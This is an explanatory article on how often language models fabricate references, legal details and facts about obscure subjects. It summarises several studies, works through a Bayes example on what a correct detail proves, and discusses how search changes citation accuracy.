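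The formula explains 60 per cent of the variation in quality. Size alone accounts for 42 per cent, and the number of works adds 18. Much of the rest comes from differences between developers. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are the same size, but Llama averaged 0.32 and Qwen only 0.05. The formula therefore predicts the quality of any particular model poorly.

It is also less certain for the largest models. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with the number of works (0.02). Smith and colleagues explain that the model did so well on most topics that there was little room for a difference. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing dropout in rural areas, but the low score rests on at most ten references, and some of those may be real papers about school dropout in general, which would lose marks for relevance.

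Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on that last topic, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are long extrapolations from models with at most 405 billion parameters.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest average quality of the 38 models, at 0.85, yet it dated Hackergame correctly and then invented its puzzles. An excellent record on one kind of detail, such as scholarly references, does not make a model reliable on another kind that appears in fewer documents.

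### Templates and half-right references

The weakest models mostly filled in a template. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were *Polyarchy*, a book from 1971, listed with different years.

Better models more often cited a real paper but got part of the reference wrong. The next table shows how SourceVerify classified references from three sizes of Llama. The middle column includes both incorrect references to real papers and doubtful cases, most of which the human reviewers judged not to be real.

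| Model | Fully confirmed | In between | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Llama, 405 billion | 72% | 15% | 13% |

A real author's name in a reference is weak evidence that the title beside it is real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references from two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 had invented 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 18 per cent. The invented references often paired a real researcher's name with a title that nobody had published.

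The request for "10 different relevant scholarly references" also made the task easier, because each model could choose the papers it recalled best. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. A request for a particular law review article gives the model no such choice, so these scores probably overstate how well models would handle it.

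### From a case's existence to its holding

Smith and colleagues compared broad topics with narrow ones, but a user who checks a founding year needs a comparison between the general facts and the details of a single subject. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), an older study of American court cases, comes closer to this. It tested four models that are now long out of date and reported that they gave false answers at least 58 per cent of the time.

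Dahl and colleagues sampled 5,000 real cases from each of the three levels of the federal courts. Their questions ranged from whether a case existed to what the court had held, meaning the legal principle the decision established. The table shows GPT-4's error rates when it had no example answers to follow. Abstentions do not count as errors.

| Question | Supreme Court | District courts |
|---|---|---|
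| Is this a real case? | 20% | 17% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 62% | 61% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 92% |
| Which earlier case does it cite? | 92% | 96% |
| What were the facts? | at least 46% | at least 71% |
| What did the court hold? | at least 60% | at least 77% |

The figures in the bottom two rows are minimums, based on 100 cases from each level. Dahl and colleagues had no answer key for those questions, so they asked each one twice and counted an error when the two answers contradicted each other. They would have missed any false answer that a model gave both times.

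GPT-4 did much better on whether a case existed than on any of its details, but the scores at the top of the table overstate what it knew. Each question about which court decided a case included the case's citation. Only Supreme Court cases appear in *U.S. Reports*, so a citation to that series revealed the answer. A citation to the district courts' series leaves 94 possible courts, and GPT-4 usually named the wrong one.

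The models also tended to answer "yes" when asked whether any given case existed. On that question, GPT-3.5 was wrong about only 0.4 per cent of the Supreme Court cases and GPT-4 about 20 per cent, but both models named the wrong author about 80 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5's low error rate on existence reflected its tendency to answer "yes", so it doesn't measure how much accurate information the model had about the cases.

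### Well-known rivers and obscure ones

A newer study, *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar drop for text that a model writes freely. In it, GPT-5 and two small models described 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. The researchers divided these subjects into three bands by how many people viewed their English Wikipedia pages. A program split each description into 25 to 30 statements, and a small Llama model checked each one against Wikipedia.

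| Subjects | GPT-5, most viewed | GPT-5, least viewed | Most viewed, with extra pages | Least viewed, with extra pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Disasters | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cars | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Each score is the share of statements that the checker found support for. In the first two columns, the checker had only the subject's own page. In the other two, it also had pages from a Wikipedia search, which cut the gap between famous and obscure subjects almost in half.

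Part of the original gap therefore came from missing evidence rather than from GPT-5's errors. An obscure river has a short page, so a true statement about it may have no support there. But the extra pages lowered the scores for famous subjects, probably by distracting the checker, so the smaller gap isn't necessarily more accurate.

River lengths are a cleaner test because the researchers could compare the numbers directly with Wikidata. GPT-5's typical error was 51 kilometres for the most viewed rivers and 99 kilometres for the least viewed, even though famous rivers are generally longer and leave more room for a large error. Some of Wikidata's figures are wrong, however. It listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156.

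Every description in this study began with a real name and probably contained some correct basic facts. Even so, between a third and a half of GPT-5's statements about obscure subjects had no support.

### What a right founding year proves

A right answer is good evidence of knowledge when it would be hard to guess. Suppose a model knows only that Hackergame is fairly recent, which leaves 16 plausible founding years. A blind guess would have a one in 16 chance of being right. For a four-word puzzle title with 1,000 plausible choices for each word, the chance would be one in a trillion. Real guesses aren't blind, and some titles are much easier than others, but a title is still usually much harder to guess than a year.

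Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?* shows how easily models can guess a year. Thelwall gave models the titles and abstracts of articles from 2021 and asked where and when each had appeared. The prompt told them to "guess" because ChatGPT often left the fields blank when asked to "report" the information.

| Model and articles | Journal right | Institution right | Year right |
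|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, uncited | 2.7% | 6.7% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4.1, uncited | 6.4% | 8.0% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, highly cited | 32.6% | 13.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4.1, highly cited | 56.8% | 18.5% | 57.0% |

On the uncited articles, GPT-4.1 named the right journal more often than GPT-4o mini but gave the right year less often. The smaller model probably did better on years because its habit of guessing was luckier, not because it knew the articles better.

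A model can get a founding year right by luck, but it may also know the year and still lack the details, because many more pages repeat the year than the details. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that, before checking anything, a user thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model knows an institution's details. Suppose also that models that know the details give the right year 95 per cent of the time, while models that don't know them give it 60 per cent of the time.

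Out of 1,000 such institutions, the model has learned the details of 300 and gives the right year for 285 of them. It hasn't learned the details of the other 700, but gives the right year for 420. It therefore gives the right year for 705 institutions and has learned the details of 285 of those. A right year raises the user's estimate that the model has learned an institution's details only from 30 to about 40 per cent.

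The table repeats this Bayes' theorem calculation for other things the user might find. The 90 and 1 per cent in the last row are also assumptions.

| What the user finds | Chance if the model knows the details | Chance if it doesn't | Estimate rises or falls from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right year, which the model could otherwise only guess | 95% | 6% | 87% |
| Right year, which many pages repeat | 95% | 60% | 40% |
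| Wrong year | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| A real title that is hard to guess | 90% | 1% | 97% |

A correct founding year is weak evidence that a model knows an institution's details, because the year is easy to learn separately. It would be strong evidence if a model that didn't know the details could get the year right only by luck. The more famous an institution is for its name and history, the weaker the evidence that the model knows its contents.

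Real data from Thelwall give a similar result. Suppose 30 per cent of a set of articles are highly cited and the rest are uncited. If GPT-4o mini gets an article's year right, the chance that the article is highly cited rises to 41 per cent, compared with 84 per cent if it gets the journal right. High citation isn't the same as the model knowing the article, but the example shows that a correct answer is much stronger evidence when it is hard to guess.

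In the table, a wrong year seems more informative than a right one because it cuts the estimate to 5 per cent. That holds only if a model that knows the details almost never gets the year wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly dated Hackergame to 2018 but still listed mostly real titles. If models that knew the details got the year wrong 20 per cent of the time, a wrong year would lower the estimate only to about 18 per cent.

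Hackergame's founding year, organiser and format often appear in the same introductory paragraph, so a model that has learned one of them has probably learned the others. Checking a second and third fact therefore adds little. If the three facts were independent, and each as informative as the right year, they would raise the estimate from 30 to 63 per cent.

### What to check first

The best detail to check first is one of the same kind as the user needs, preferably one that would be hard to guess. For Hackergame, a user could search a player's write-up for the oddest title on the model's list. For a law review article, it is better to check the exact title than the author or the journal, because models attach real names to invented titles.

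One real title is good evidence that the model has learned something about the puzzles, but it doesn't show that the rest of the list is real. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a title that was probably made up alongside about six real ones for the same year. Checking a random sample helps, but it can miss the false titles. If five titles in a list of 25 are false, a random check of five will miss all of them 29 per cent of the time, and a check of ten will miss them about 6 per cent of the time. Anyone who plans to rely on a particular title should therefore check that title.

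A failed search isn't proof of fabrication either. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of research agents in biomedicine, at first overstated the number of invented identifiers more than tenfold because it counted temporary database failures as missing records. SourceVerify failed to confirm 17 real papers, and the reference to each one contained an error. A user who can't find a reference should search for the title alone before deciding that the model made it up.

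A model that declines to describe a contest that doesn't exist may still invent puzzles for a small real one, so asking about a fake contest is too easy a test of whether to trust the model. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries. Models were more likely to decline when the item was invented and more likely to give false details when it was real but obscure. This fits the third view, since a real name is more likely to have appeared somewhere in the training text.

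The wording of a question can also lead a model to make an error. Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 when the Supreme Court had overruled cases that it had never overruled, and the model gave a false year 53 per cent of the time. It is safer to ask whether something happened before asking when, although a "yes" also needs checking. Repeating a question can expose guesses that change, but not those the model makes every time.

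### When to ask for sources

A user should ask for sources whenever a detail matters, but a model without search recalls sources the same way it recalls other details. When Fan and colleagues required models to cite a source for every factual claim, Claude Opus 4.5 without search gave a faulty reference for 38.6 per cent of its claims in answers to research questions. A recalled reference is still useful because it gives the user something definite to look up, but it isn't evidence for the claim until the user has found it.

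Asking for sources at the start of a conversation is better than asking late in a long one. Fan and colleagues simulated conversations with two follow-up questions, and between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later. The model receives the whole conversation each time it answers, so an early error becomes part of the text it continues. After finding a false reference, it is better to start a new conversation than to continue the old one.

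### What search fixes

A model should search when few pages are likely to state the detail, when the detail may have changed since training, or when an error would have serious consequences. It rarely needs to search for the founding year of a famous university, but it almost always does for a ruling by a minor tribunal or the room where a student group held a lecture in 2015.

Google's FACTS benchmark gives a rough idea of the benefit. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports these scores:

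| Model | Questions answered from memory | Questions answered with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so the differences between them don't measure the effect of search alone. Kalai and colleagues' results suggest that Claude Opus 4.5's low score from memory may also be partly due to its readiness to abstain.

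Fan and colleagues tested models with and without search on a benchmark of 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. An automated judge took individual claims from the answers and looked up the cited sources, reading the full text where it could. A claim failed if its reference was wrong or if the source did not support it. For programming, the judge instead looked for invented software packages and functions, and failed the whole response if it found one.

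The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with search, still had an average failure rate of 30.2 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent without search. The rate for GPT-5.2 with thinking fell from 53.8 to 38.2 per cent with search. But GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions rose from 33.5 to 35.6 per cent, and Claude's on programming from 25.7 to 29.0 per cent.

A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, so the models did not necessarily fabricate 30 or 38 per cent of their claims. The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with two human reviewers 97 per cent of the time about whether the reference was right, but only 88 per cent about whether the source supported the claim. Both models are about a year old.

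The results for research questions show where the remaining failures come from.

| Configuration | Faulty reference | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of the faulty references but left many claims that their sources did not support. Fan and colleagues suggest that many pages repeat a paper's title, while its detailed findings often appear only in the full text. The models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they may have seen little more than a title and an abstract. A model in that position has the general facts about a paper but invents its contents, much as DeepSeek V4 Pro did with Hackergame.

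In other tests too, models more often cite real sources that don't support their claims than sources that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the linked page supported the claim for 78 per cent of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 per cent of those from Claude with search. Both results are better than those Fan and colleagues found, probably because Fan and colleagues asked harder questions.

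Newer research agents, which run many searches before they write, rarely invent a source. In *OpenBioRQ*, about 35 of 4,863 identifiers (0.7 per cent) were fabricated. One model, GLM-5.1, did much worse than the others, with about 15 per cent of its identifiers fabricated. These were mostly clinical trial registration numbers that it had supplied "based on training knowledge" instead of looking them up. Across all the citations, those that led to the wrong paper were much more common than fabricated ones, at around 16 per cent, although non-expert human reviewers flagged fewer of them.

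*BizSage* (2026) found the same pattern in agents that write surveys of business research. Its own system invented none of its 894 citations, and two rival systems invented five and two. But around 40 per cent of the real papers cited by one rival, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields. A check that only confirmed that the papers existed would have passed all of them.

To check a detail given by a model with search, a user has to open the source and find the passage that states it. For a puzzle from the Hackergame contest, that means finding the puzzle's title in the organisers' repository for the right year. A link to the repository shows only that the contest exists, which the model may have been able to state without searching.
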